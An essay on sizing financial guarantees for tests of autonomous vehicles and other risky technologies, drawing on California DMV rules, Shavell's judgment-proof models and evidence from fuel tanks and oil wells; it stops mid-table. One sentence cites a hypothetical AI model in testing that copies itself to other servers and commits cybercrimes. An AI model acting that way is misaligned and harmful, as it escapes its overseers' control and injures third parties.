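# How large should financial guarantees be for testing autonomous systems?

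## What a financial guarantee is and why rare disasters matter

A financial guarantee is a company's proof, before it starts a dangerous activity, that money will be available to pay for harm the activity may do. In the United States, operators of landfills, oil tankers, mines, offshore wells and nuclear power stations have to give one, as the economist James Boyd (2001) describes in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*. A company that wants to test self-driving cars on public roads in California must also give one, by showing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it can pay $5 million. California DMV (2026) kept that figure in the January draft of its latest rules, which it adopted in April.

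Under the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for a Manufacturer's Testing Permit*, the $5 million is for court judgments over injury, death and property damage that arise from running the cars on public roads. The sum is the same for a company with one car as for a company with several hundred, and the rule does not tie it to any estimate of what a bad crash could cost. Five million dollars would cover much of the harm from a collision that injured one person. But California now allows tests of heavy trucks too, and a truck that ran into a full bus could do many times as much damage.

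### Who pays under a bond, a policy and self-insurance

Suppose a test car hits a cyclist and a court orders the company to pay her $3 million. California accepts a surety bond, an insurance policy or self-insurance as proof that the company can pay, and the source of the cyclist's money depends on which one the company uses.

A surety bond is a contract between three parties. *Surety Bonds*, from North Carolina's insurance regulator (NCDOI), calls them the principal (here the car company), the obligee (whoever the bond protects) and the surety, usually an insurance company, which promises to step in if the principal does not perform. The car company is supposed to pay the cyclist itself, and under the *Surety Bond* section of the California Code of Regulations, the surety becomes liable only if the company fails to pay a final judgment. California's *Civil Code section 2847* then requires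 the company to reimburse the surety, including its costs, so the surety can recover its loss if the company has money left. A bond is therefore more like co-signing a loan than like insurance. *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (Tawil 2003), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, likewise says that a mining bond leaves ultimate responsibility with the mine operator, whether or not the operator is solvent.

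Bonds are cheap because sureties expect to pay rarely. Tawil gives yearly prices of 0.37% to 3.5% of face value for mining bonds in the 1980s and 1990s. At those rates, a $5 million bond would cost between $18,500 and $175,000 a year. But California's standard form, the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Surety Bond* (2020), caps the surety's total payment for all claims at $5 million. If the surety has paid the cyclist her $3 million and a second victim then wins $4 million, only $2 million remains for him.

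With liability insurance, the insurer pays the cyclist, less any deductible, whether or not the company is solvent. The insurer does not normally ask the company for the money back, because it has already charged a premium for taking on the risk. Boyd warns regulators to check the policy for exclusions and to check whether it is a "claims-made" policy, which covers only claims reported during the policy period, or an "occurrence" policy, which also covers later claims if the cause fell within that period. If a company tests for one year, drops its claims-made policy and is sued in the third year, the policy does not cover the lawsuit. Standard car, property and liability policies do not usually cover the risks of self-driving cars and robots, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), so a tester cannot rely on them.

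Self-insurance involves no outside payer. To get a certificate under the California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* section, the company submits audited accounts that show a net worth of at least $5 million over the three preceding years. If the cyclist wins, the company pays her from its own funds, but her judgment may come years after those accounts, when the company may no longer have the money. Officials and others whom the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed about coal mining described the resulting difficulties for regulators, who find it hard to judge a mining firm's financial health and hard to obtain a replacement guarantee once the firm is no longer healthy. A captive insurer, which is owned by the firm it insures, looks like bought insurance on paper but, in Boyd's view, presents many of the same monitoring problems.

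| Form of guarantee | If the company can pay the $3 million | If the company is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | The company pays; the surety pays nothing | The surety pays, then claims the sum from what is left of the company |
| Liability insurance | The insurer pays, less any deductible | The insurer pays, less any deductible |
| Self-insurance | The company pays | The cyclist competes with other creditors for what is left |

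Sureties and insurers can fail too. Boyd cites government figures showing that, from 1984 to 1990, about 0.85% of property and casualty insurers became insolvent in an average year, and the US Treasury removed about 0.95% of sureties a year from its approved list. These risks are small and have little to do with any one test. A self-insured company is in a worse position because the accident that creates the debt may also ruin the company.

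### Harm, liability cap and guarantee amount

A company that must guarantee $5 million can lose more than that. The guarantee amount is the sum that the company must prove, beforehand, that it can pay. It is separate from the harm, which is the accident's total cost to everyone who suffers from it, and from the liability cap, which is the most that the law can make the company pay. Many activities have no liability cap.

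In a larger accident, with invented figures, the harm is $40 million, the law caps liability at $25 million, and the company has met its $5 million guarantee requirement with an insurance policy. The company has $8 million of its own. Because of the cap, the victims cannot claim $15 million of their loss. Of the $25 million owed, the insurer pays $5 million and the company pays $8 million, which leaves it with nothing. The company still owes the remaining $12 million but cannot pay it. The victims receive $13 million, about a third of what they lost. If the company had self-insured, they would have received only $8 million, because the $5 million it showed the regulator would have been part of its own $8 million.

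If lawmakers abolished only the cap, the company would owe $40 million, but the victims would still receive $13 million. If lawmakers kept the cap but raised the guarantee amount to $25 million, the victims would receive $25 million. If the company were worth $50 billion, the guarantee amount would hardly matter, and the cap would almost entirely determine how much the victims receive.

Boyd reports that the first major spill from a ship after Congress rewrote the oil-pollution law in 1990 did damage valued at $90 million, while the ship had to carry a guarantee of only $10 million. He also notes that a firm's legal liability is not generally limited to its guarantee amount. California's bond form, for example, limits what the surety pays but not what the company owes. Ships that carry oil are an exception, because the law set the cap on the shipowner's liability equal to the guarantee amount,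 which may be one reason people confuse the two. The shipowner loses the protection of the cap if gross negligence caused the spill, but the guarantor still owes no more than the sum in its contract.

What a company owes also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it must pay only if it took less care than the law requires. California's bond covers only unpaid judgments, so the rule affects whether the bond pays. If a company causes $40 million in harm under a negligence rule but took proper care, it owes nothing and the bond pays nothing.

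A company that owes more than it owns cannot pay its debts in full, and it has less reason to be careful. Shavell (2005) calls such a company "judgment-proof" in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

### Many small losses and one huge one

Whether $5 million is a lot depends on which accidents we consider. A tail loss is far larger and far less likely than a typical loss. The name comes from a graph of losses, in which common small losses form a hump on the left and rare large ones form a long, thin tail on the right.

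This example, again with invented figures, has 1,000 test programmes. Most do no harm. Two hundred cause a loss of $100,000 each, say a damaged car and a broken arm, for a total of $20 million. One causes a loss of $500 million, which is 96% of the $520 million lost across all the programmes.

If every programme had a $5 million guarantee, the guarantees would cover the $20 million of small losses and $5 million of the large one. That is just under 5% of the $520 million total. But they would cover 200 of the 201 accidents in full, or 99.5%, so a regulator who reviewed the accident files would conclude that $5 million was ample.

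Experience corrects this mistake slowly. After the first 50 programmes, the chance that nobody has yet seen the $500 million accident is about 95%. The average recorded loss would then be far below the true average of $520,000 per programme, and a guarantee based on it would be far too small. Real losses may be less lopsided than these, and for some activities they probably are. But a record of small accidents cannot show how lopsided the losses are, because we would expect such a record in either case.

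Some guarantees avoid the difficulty because they cover a cost that is certain to arise. Boyd separates these known obligations, such as covering and replanting a landfill when it closes, from uncertain liabilities, such as a leak from the same landfill into the groundwater. A guarantee for a test covers uncertain liabilities. The regulator needs only a decent cost estimate for a known obligation, but an uncertain liability may range from nothing to a very large sum, and someone has to choose a figure within that range. Boyd observes that legislators and regulators always choose a finite sum, even where the possible damage has no real upper limit.

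### Why a test differs from normal operation

California defines testing as running autonomous vehicles on public roads to assess, demonstrate and validate what the driving system can do. Because a company tests when it does not yet know what the system can do, the guarantee amount is harder to set than it would be for a business with decades of claims records.

A test covers too few miles to provide much evidence about rare disasters. California's 2026 rules require a company to complete 50,000 miles at each phase of testing for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. If serious crashes happen at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance that a car completes 50,000 miles without one is e^(−50,000*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 in 50,000. At 95% confidence, a clean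 record therefore rules out only rates worse than roughly one serious crash every 17,000 miles for cars, or every 167,000 miles for trucks. If a disaster happens once in 100 million miles on average, a 50,000-mile test has about a one in 2,000 chance of encountering it.

Companies can add evidence from simulation, closed tracks and roads elsewhere, which helps most with failures that someone has already thought of. Under the 2026 rules, a company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The description of its testing may include how it deals with "unknown unsafe scenarios". There is no agreed standard for judging a safety case. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), California DMV acknowledged that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems.

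A financial guarantee matters more to a cyclist sharing the road with a test car than to anyone inside the car. An employee in the car has taken the job, and a member of the public who rides along has chosen to get in, but the cyclist has not agreed to the risk. She probably does not know that a test is under way, so she could not have refused it, asked for payment or bought insurance with it in mind. She also has no contract with the company, and if the car injures her, a legal claim against the company may be her main way to recover her losses.

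Tests are small, the company can stop them at once, and in the early phase a trained driver at the wheel takes over when the system fails. These features make accidents less frequent, but they do much less to limit how bad the worst one could be. A test fleet with a hundredth of a commercial fleet's mileage might have a hundredth of the crashes, but a truck that hits a bus does the same damage on a test run as on a delivery. A guarantee reduced in proportion to mileage would therefore be too small for the worst accidents, when victims need it most.

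Boyd argues that a guarantee should cover the largest realistic cost. For a new kind of machine, nobody has the track record needed to estimate that cost, and Shavell points out that a high requirement can also shut out people whose activity would do more good than harm. The difficulty is the same whether the company is testing a car, a rocket or one of the most capable AI models. How large should the guarantee be when ordinary accidents cost little, most of the expected harm may come from a disaster that has not happened yet, and the company may be unable to pay for that disaster?

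## Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

A company with $5 billion loses at most $5 billion in a disaster, whether its victims lose $10 billion or $100 billion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) modelled how such a company behaves. On its account, a financial guarantee can change what a company does before any accident, as well as pay victims afterwards. Shavell later suggested that changing the company's behaviour may be the better reason to require a guarantee. Lawsuits are a costly way to compensate people. In a survey of the US tort system that Shavell cited in 2005, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

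### The model

Suppose a company's activity can cause one kind of accident, which does harm *h*. If the company spends *x* on care, the accident happens with probability *p*(*x*). More care makes the accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Liability is strict, so the company owes *h* after any accident, but it has only *y* in assets, which is less than *h*.

Society as a whole bears the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by its size. The best level of care makes this total as small as possible:

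*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The company pays for the same care, but an accident costs it only its assets. It therefore minimises a different total:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

At the lowest point of either total, one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If *p*′(*x*) is the change in probability per extra dollar of care (a negative number), the conditions are:

- for society, −*p*′(*x*) × *h* = 1
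- for the company, −*p*′(*x*) × *y* = 1

The company should spend on care until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. Instead, it stops when the last dollar saves only one dollar of its own expected payments. This is too early, because the company can pay only *y*, which is less than the harm *h*. Another dollar of care would still prevent about *h*/*y* dollars of expected harm, or $20 for a company with $5 billion that could cause $100 billion of damage.

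If a company's assets are small enough, even the first dollar it spends on care saves it less than a dollar, so it spends nothing. Shavell proved that the poorest companies take no care and that care then rises with assets.

### An example in millions of dollars

Let *p*(*x*) = 0.01 × e^(−*x*/10) and *h* = 100,000, with money in millions of dollars, so the disaster costs $100 billion. A company that takes no care has a 1% chance of causing it, and each $10 million spent on care cuts the remaining chance by about 63%.

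For a company that can pay in full, the condition becomes 100 × e^(−*x*/10) = 1, so *x* = 10 × ln 100, or about 46. For a company with assets of 5,000, the condition is 5 × e^(−*x*/10) = 1, so *x* is about 16. With assets of 1,000, the condition is e^(−*x*/10) = 1, so *x* is zero, as it is for any company with fewer assets.

| Assets | Care | Chance of disaster | Company's expected payment | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
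|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 46 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10 | 56 |
| 50,000 | 39 | 0.0002 | 10 | 20 | 59 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 0.002 | 10 | 200 | 216 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The company with $5 billion spends $30 million less on care than it should, and expected harm rises by $190 million. Suppose one of its engineers asks for another $1 million to spend on care. That would lower the chance of disaster from 0.002 to about 0.0018, saving the company $0.95 million in expected payments and reducing total expected harm by $19 million. The company would lose slightly by agreeing, so it refuses.

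Most of the damage comes from the companies with the fewest assets, at the bottom of the table. A company that could pay half the harm takes almost as much care as one that could pay all of it, and the total cost is only $3 million higher. The formula for *p*(*x*), which is invented here, determines how quickly care declines as assets fall, but companies with fewer assets take less care whatever the formula.

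Shavell showed that a negligence rule reduces the problem, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, a company with more than about $37 billion would spend the full $46 million on care to avoid liability. A company with $5 billion would still find it cheaper to be negligent and would take as little care as under strict liability.

### Activities that are not worth their risk

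Companies that cannot pay also take up activities they should avoid. A company goes ahead if the benefit exceeds what it expects to spend on care and damages. The company with $5 billion expects to spend $16 million on care and $10 million on damages, so it goes ahead if the benefit exceeds $26 million. But the full cost of the activity, including harm the company could not pay for, is $216 million.

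For example, a company that could not pay for the whole disaster might expect to gain $74 million from a project worth $100 million, while society as a whole, including the company, would expect to lose $116 million. If a company that could pay for the whole disaster ran the same project, it would cost $56 million and leave society $44 million better off.

Shavell gave the case of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. A safety regulator could make the utility run the plant carefully, but the utility still would not pay for the harm it can be expected to cause, so it may build a plant that it should not have built. The size of this error varies. If a regulator could force the $5 billion company in the example to spend the full $46 million on care, the company would go ahead with anything worth more than $46.5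 million, although the true cost is $56 million. That error is small compared with the one the company makes without regulation. But a regulator often cannot tell what care the company should take, particularly during a test.

### Minimum assets and whom they shut out

A government can instead bar companies from an activity if their assets fall below a minimum. A self-insurance rule does this to companies that have no other form of guarantee. In 2005 Shavell worked out what the minimum should be when the government can observe a company's assets but not its care or its gain from the activity.

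Raising the minimum removes the companies that take the least care and have the weakest reasons to stay out. It also removes some companies that ought to operate, since their benefits exceed their expected harm even with poor care. The best minimum balances these effects. Shavell proved that some minimum is worth having if and only if the average benefit from the activity is less than the expected harm with no care, which is $1 billion in the worked example.

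He also proved that the best minimum is always below the full harm. In the example, a company with $99 billion takes very nearly the right amount of care, and the shortfall in care costs society about $500 in total. If its project is worth $100 million, a minimum of $100 billion would keep the company out and lose a net gain of $44 million to save that $500. The regulator should let it in, and should keep lowering the minimum until the companies newly admitted do as much harm as good.

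The best minimum can be far below the full harm. It falls as projects become more valuable, because keeping companies out then loses more value. In the example, the best minimum would be about $46 billion if every project were worth $60 million, about $13.5 billion if each were worth $100 million, and about $2 billion if each were worth $500 million. A regulator using this model therefore needs to estimate the value of the activity as well as its danger.

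Shavell made the same point with a simpler case, in which care has no effect. An activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Two thirds of the people who might take it up would gain 5, and the rest would gain 15. Only those who would gain 15 should take part. Someone who would gain 5 has no reason to take part once he has 50 at stake, because his expected loss is also 5. Requiring assets of at least 50 therefore keeps out everyone who should stay out. Raising the minimum to 100 would achieve nothing more and would exclude people with assets between 50 and 100 who would gain 15.

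Asset requirements mostly shut out small or new operators with good projects. In his 1986 paper, Shavell imagined a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss was about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners willing to pay $100,000 for the right to operate, and some of them might have run the plant well enough.

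Such a rule does less harm to a company that can raise the money from investors and carry on. Shavell concluded that the best minimum is higher when companies can do this, though it still tends to be below the full harm because raising capital costs money. He expected the requirement to shut out fewer companies if they could meet it with insurance, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can see how careful they are.

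### Customers and strangers

In *Minimum Asset Requirements*, Shavell (2002) compared firms that injure strangers with firms that injure their own customers and found that requiring a minimum level of assets can help only when the victims are strangers.

Suppose customers know how risky a product is and how much the seller could pay. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of harm when the seller takes care *x*. If the seller can pay only *y* of a harm *h*, each buyer expects an uncompensated loss of *p*(*x*) × (*h* − *y*) and will pay that much less for the product. The seller also expects to pay damages of *p*(*x*) × *y*. The lower price and the damages together cost the seller *p*(*x*) × *h*, the full expected harm, so it takes the right amount of care even though it could not pay a full judgment. Requiring a minimum ability to pay would only drive out small firms that were already taking enough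 care.

The result also holds if customers cannot see a firm's assets, because well-funded firms will publish audited accounts to get a better price, and customers will assume that firms that don't are poorly funded. If customers cannot see the risk, poorly funded firms take too little care. But in Shavell's model customers can infer this from the firm's assets and adjust what they are willing to pay, so they buy only when the purchase is worthwhile.

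A cyclist who shares the road with a test car cannot respond to the danger by paying the company less, as a customer could. Without a minimum financial guarantee, firms that endanger strangers charge too little and produce too much. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt third parties, and expects liability to matter more for third parties. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the subject. One of his examples of a third-party catastrophe is an AI model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes.

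Some customers are hardly better placed than strangers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the judgment-proof argument to young companies that sell legal help from AI systems. Many of their users come because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they would struggle to prove that bad advice had caused their loss. The customers Shavell describes can infer the risk from a seller's accounts, but a tenant with an eviction notice probably cannot, so a guarantee might still be worth having.

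### Care that limits the size of a disaster

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely but does not change how bad it is, as when a careful pilot avoids a crash. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, pointed out that many precautions instead reduce the harm an accident causes. Lifeboats, for example, save many lives after a shipwreck but do nothing to prevent one.

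Some precautions, like lifeboats, reduce the harm an accident causes. If the harm would still exceed a company's assets, the company loses everything however large the bill is, so money spent on reducing the bill slightly is wasted. A company that cannot pay will therefore take no precautions of this kind unless they reduce the harm to an amount it can survive and cost less than accepting the risk of ruin.

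For example, suppose a disaster has a fixed chance of 1 in 1,000 and causes harm of 100,000 × e^(−*x*/10), again in millions, when the company spends *x* on containment. The ideal spending is about $23 million, which reduces the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion. A company with $20 billion could pay for the smaller disaster in full, so its expected cost would be $33 million, made up of $23 million for containment and $10 million in damages. If it spends nothing on containment, it can lose only its $20 billion, so its expected cost is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million. The company therefore does better by spending nothing, which leaves the harm from a disaster at $100 billion.

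In general, if *c* is the ideal spending and *h*(*c*) the harm that remains, the company takes care only when its assets are at least:

*h*(*c*) + *c*/*p*

In this example, the threshold is about $33 billion. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, used this threshold to redo Shavell's analysis of minimum assets. They found that banning every party below the threshold can be the best policy, provided that the expected harm without care ($100 million in the example) is at least as large as the average benefit to the companies at the threshold that would choose to go ahead.

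Shavell's reason for admitting companies that fall just short of the threshold no longer applies, because a company slightly below $33 billion takes no care at all, rather than almost as much as one slightly above it. The minimum can therefore exceed the harm that a well-run operation would cause. A regulator who estimated that harm at $10 billion and followed Shavell's rule would set the minimum below $10 billion, when the right figure might be $33 billion.

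This matters for tail losses because *c*/*p* grows as the event becomes less likely. A $23 million precaution against an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds $23 billion to the assets a company needs before it has a financial reason to act. If the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and is bad enough to justify the same precaution, the extra is $230 billion, which few companies have. For the rarest disasters, a company's assets may therefore far exceed the harm it would cause if it were careful, and it may still have no financial reason to take the precaution.

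In most dangerous activities, a company can take care both to prevent accidents and to limit the harm they do. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that a company with moderate assets may skip the measures that limit harm and then spend too much on preventing accidents, because an accident would now ruin it. A shipowner in this position buys excellent navigation equipment but no lifeboats. An inspector who checked only the navigation equipment would think the ship unusually safe.

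### Reputation, managers and courts

Economists have some evidence that having few assets affects companies' behaviour as these models predict. Trout reports that studies of environmental liability find strong signs of this effect. But companies have other reasons to be careful or careless, and the models omit most of them.

Evidence on environmental harm suggests that fear for its reputation would do little to restrain a company that the courts cannot. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that violators lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, so little of the loss came from damage to their reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and found the same with newer data. Both results are averages over many violations, and a company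 that caused a famous disaster could fare much worse.

Bankruptcy can also cost the owners the profits they would have made later, as well as the assets they hold now. If the company with $5 billion in the main example also expected future profits worth $20 billion, it would act as if it had $25 billion at stake. It would spend $32 million on care and cause expected harm of $40 million instead of $200 million. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that the prospect of losing future profits can push care above the efficient level when lawsuits are the main threat to a firm's survival. When poor sales are the main threat, as for a start-up running out of cash, the firm takes even less care than the basic model predicts, because spending on safety brings insolvency closer.

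Poor companies may also be too careful, because they cannot lose in court the money they have already spent on safety. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) examines when this happens. The effect is small for rare disasters. If the chance of disaster is 0.002, a dollar of care effectively costs the company 99.8 cents.

Managers may not weigh risks the way the model assumes a company does. They hold their posts for a few years, and at an annual probability of 0.002, a manager who stays for five years has about a 1% chance of seeing the disaster. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, although older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes seem to manage such risks better. He adds that a government cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail. A company that expects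 a rescue has less to lose than its accounts show.

All of these models also assume that the victims can sue and win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm from AI can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. If victims of the $100 billion disaster won only a quarter of the time, a company with $100 billion would expect to pay $25 billion on average, so it would take no more care than a company with $25 billion whose victims always won. Requiring it to hold more money would not help, because victims would go unpaid only when their lawsuits failed.

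In the most extreme case, a disaster would bring down the legal system or kill most of the people who could sue, and the company would pay no damages however rich it was. Its owners would presumably suffer along with everyone else and want to avoid such a disaster, but they would want that just as much if the guarantee were zero.

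## How bonds, insurance and self-insurance change behaviour

Suppose a company worth $600 million must guarantee $500 million before it runs a test. It can use an insurance policy, a surety bond or its own assets. The table shows who would lose money in a $300 million accident and in a $10 billion disaster. The figures are based on a policy with a $50 million deductible and exclude the price of the policy or bond.

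| Form of guarantee | $300 million accident | $10 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Company loses $50 million, insurer $250 million | Company loses $600 million, insurer $500 million |
| Surety bond | Company loses $300 million, surety nothing | Company loses $600 million, surety $500 million |
| Self-insurance | Company loses $300 million | Company loses $600 million |

The company loses everything in the disaster, whichever form of guarantee it chose. But under an insurance policy or a bond, an outsider also stands to lose $500 million, so it has a reason to check on the company beforehand.

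### When insurers can see how careful a company is

A company that could not pay for the harm it might do has little reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he buys $1,000 of cover for $100, his expected cost rises to $1,090, because he still has $9,900 to lose and the insurance payout would go to his victims.

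Whether compulsory insurance makes a company more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell studied the usual rule, under which a company's own assets and its insurance cover must together reach the guarantee amount. Suppose the company from the last section's main example, which has $5 billion and could cause a $100 billion disaster, must guarantee the full $100 billion. Suppose also, unrealistically, that an insurer will sell it the other $95 billion of cover at a price equal to the expected payout.

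An insurer that can observe how much care a company takes charges careful companies less. Each extra dollar spent on care lowers both the premium and the risk to the company's own assets, and together these savings equal the reduction in expected harm. The company therefore spends the ideal $46 million on care instead of $16 million, which cuts expected harm from $200 million to $10 million. Its premium is about $9.5 million.

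If the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, the premium cannot depend on it, so the company considers only its own assets when it decides how much to spend on care. The insurer expects this and charges about $198 million. Paying the premium leaves the company with a little less to lose, so it cuts its spending on care from $16.1 million to $15.7 million. This makes the disaster slightly more likely and raises expected harm from $200 million to $208 million.

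This is an unusual form of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Moral hazard usually affects people who could have paid the full loss themselves. For example, someone with $200,000 who might owe $100,000 has only $20,000 at stake after buying $80,000 of insurance.

An insurer makes the company pay for the risk it creates, even if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is. In the last section, the company would have gone ahead with a $100 million project that left society $116 million worse off. It would drop the project if it had to pay a $198 million premium.

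Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care people take, but that either may do better if they cannot. In one of his examples, a person with assets of 50 might cause harm of 100, and spending 2.49 on care would cut the probability from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, he takes care because it saves him 2.50 in expected losses. If he has to buy insurance, the premium leaves him with less than 46.34 to lose, so care would save him less than 2.32 and he stops taking it.

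### Deductibles, prices and inspections

A deductible limits moral hazard by leaving the first part of any loss with the company. If the law required a policy for the whole $100 billion with no deductible, and the insurer could not observe care, the company would lose nothing beyond its premium in a disaster. It would therefore take no care, and expected harm would be $1 billion. A deductible equal to everything the company had left after paying its premium would bring spending on care back to about $15.7 million. But a company cannot pay a deductible larger than its assets, so a deductible alone cannot make it more careful than it would be without insurance.

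An insurer that wants more care than that has to tie its prices or conditions to what the company does. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) describes how insurers of underground fuel tanks do both. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. It took 10% off for an advanced leak detector and added 10% to 20% after a leak. Insurers often refused to cover tanks that fell short of new federal standards, even when the law still allowed owners to use them. They could also cancel the cover of an owner who had concealed an earlier leak. Nuclear insurers go further and inspect the plants they cover.

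An insurer can easily find out a tank's age and materials and compare it with thousands of others, but the safety of a new kind of test may depend on decisions inside the company that an outsider cannot easily see or judge.

An insurer's effort also depends on how much it could lose. Suppose the company with $5 billion has a $500 million policy, and an inspection would cut the chance of the $100 billion disaster from 0.002 to 0.0018. The inspection would prevent $20 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $100,000 in expected payouts. If the inspection costs $1 million, the insurer has no financial reason to pay for it. A guarantee far below the possible harm therefore leads to too little monitoring, as well as too little money for victims.

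### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work where fines do not, partly because small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt. A policy change in Michigan let researchers see what happens when insurers start charging for risk.

From the late 1980s, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly at filling stations, to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund that met this requirement for owners. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition, and got most of their money from a fuel tax.

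By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Yin, Kunreuther and White compared leaks before and after the change. The yearly number of leaks per 100 sites fell from 6.51 to 2.56 in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. Michigan's larger fall meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, that saved about $400 million over the eight years.

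About the same share of sites closed in Michigan and Illinois, so closures do not explain Michigan's larger drop in leaks. Among sites that stayed open throughout, leaks per 100 fell from 8.08 to 3.51 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Owners of these Michigan sites also got rid of more of their old tanks.

Some of the difference may have other causes. Michigan began with more tanks over 20 years old, and a federal deadline in 1998 forced owners in every state to upgrade or close old tanks, so leaks might have fallen faster in Michigan anyway. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because inspectors check the ground when an owner removes a tank and the fine for hiding a leak is $11,000 a day.

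The study compares insurance priced by risk with nearly free public cover. It supports Shavell's result for insurers that can observe how much care policyholders take, but it cannot show whether cover that isn't priced by risk is better or worse than no cover.

### What a surety asks for

A surety can recover from the company whatever it pays out, so it checks carefully whether the company could repay it. This right avoids the usual moral hazard in accidents the company can afford, because the company ultimately bears the whole cost. If a disaster bankrupts the company, the right is worth little, and the surety loses money as an insurer would.

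Sureties protect themselves by charging risky companies more and by demanding collateral, which is money or other assets that the surety can keep if it has to pay. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that sureties typically charged Texas oil and gas producers 1% to 2.5% of a bond's face value each year. A producer with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay more than 10% to 15% and have to provide collateral too. By Boomhower's estimate, a producer with five wells might pay $330 a year if the surety considered it safe and $2,475 if not.

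Collateral solves the problem of disappearing assets, but when a disaster is unlikely, it is expensive relative to the expected payout. Suppose a surety demands full collateral for a $500 million bond and invests it at 4%, while the company could have earned 12% by using the money in its business. The bond then costs the company $40 million a year in lost earnings. If the chance of a disaster is 0.2% a year, the expected payout is $1 million a year. An insurer that covers many unrelated risks can hold much less capital for each one, because they are unlikely to produce large losses at the same time.

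The cost grows if the harm could take years to appear. A mining company can get its collateral back once it has restored the land. But if a test could cause an illness that appears 20 years later, the surety can't safely return the collateral early. At $40 million a year in lost earnings, 20 years of collateral would cost the company running the test $800 million, more than the face value of the bond.

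Small companies find large bonds especially hard to obtain. In 2024 the US government raised a minimum bond for oil and gas producers on federal land from $25,000 to $500,000. In Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026), an industry representative said the increase could have put many small operators out of business. Wyoming set up a state-backed bonding pool to help them. If such a pool charged safe and dangerous operators the same price, it would have the same weakness as Michigan's old tank fund.

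But the old minimums left much of the clean-up cost unguaranteed. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, cites government findings that the average federal bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well, while the estimated clean-up cost was $71,000.

### Texas oil and gas producers

The most detailed evidence on bonds comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), which studies a Texas law that required every oil and gas producer to have a bond. Before the law, small firms did most of the recorded damage. Boomhower's 2015 thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, shows that the smallest firms, which together accounted for 20% of production, left almost all of the "orphan" wells. Companies abandon these wells without sealing them, so they can pollute groundwater. The state was also failing to collect about two thirds of the fines it imposed on producers, most often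 because the company had gone out of business and had no assets.

Texas had required some producers to have bonds since 1991, but those with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. The legislature ended this option in 2001. A producer then had to guarantee $2 for each foot of well depth or buy a single bond for all its wells, which cost less for large operators. A $25,000 bond covered up to 10 wells, and a $250,000 bond covered more than 100. Almost all producers who needed a bond bought one from a surety or bank instead of depositing their own money.

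Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered, not on its safety or finances, so Boomhower could compare similar firms that came under the requirement at different times.

A table in Boomhower's *Online Appendix* to the article gives the annual percentage of firms that left the industry, with each year running from March to February. The requirement took effect in 2002.

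| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
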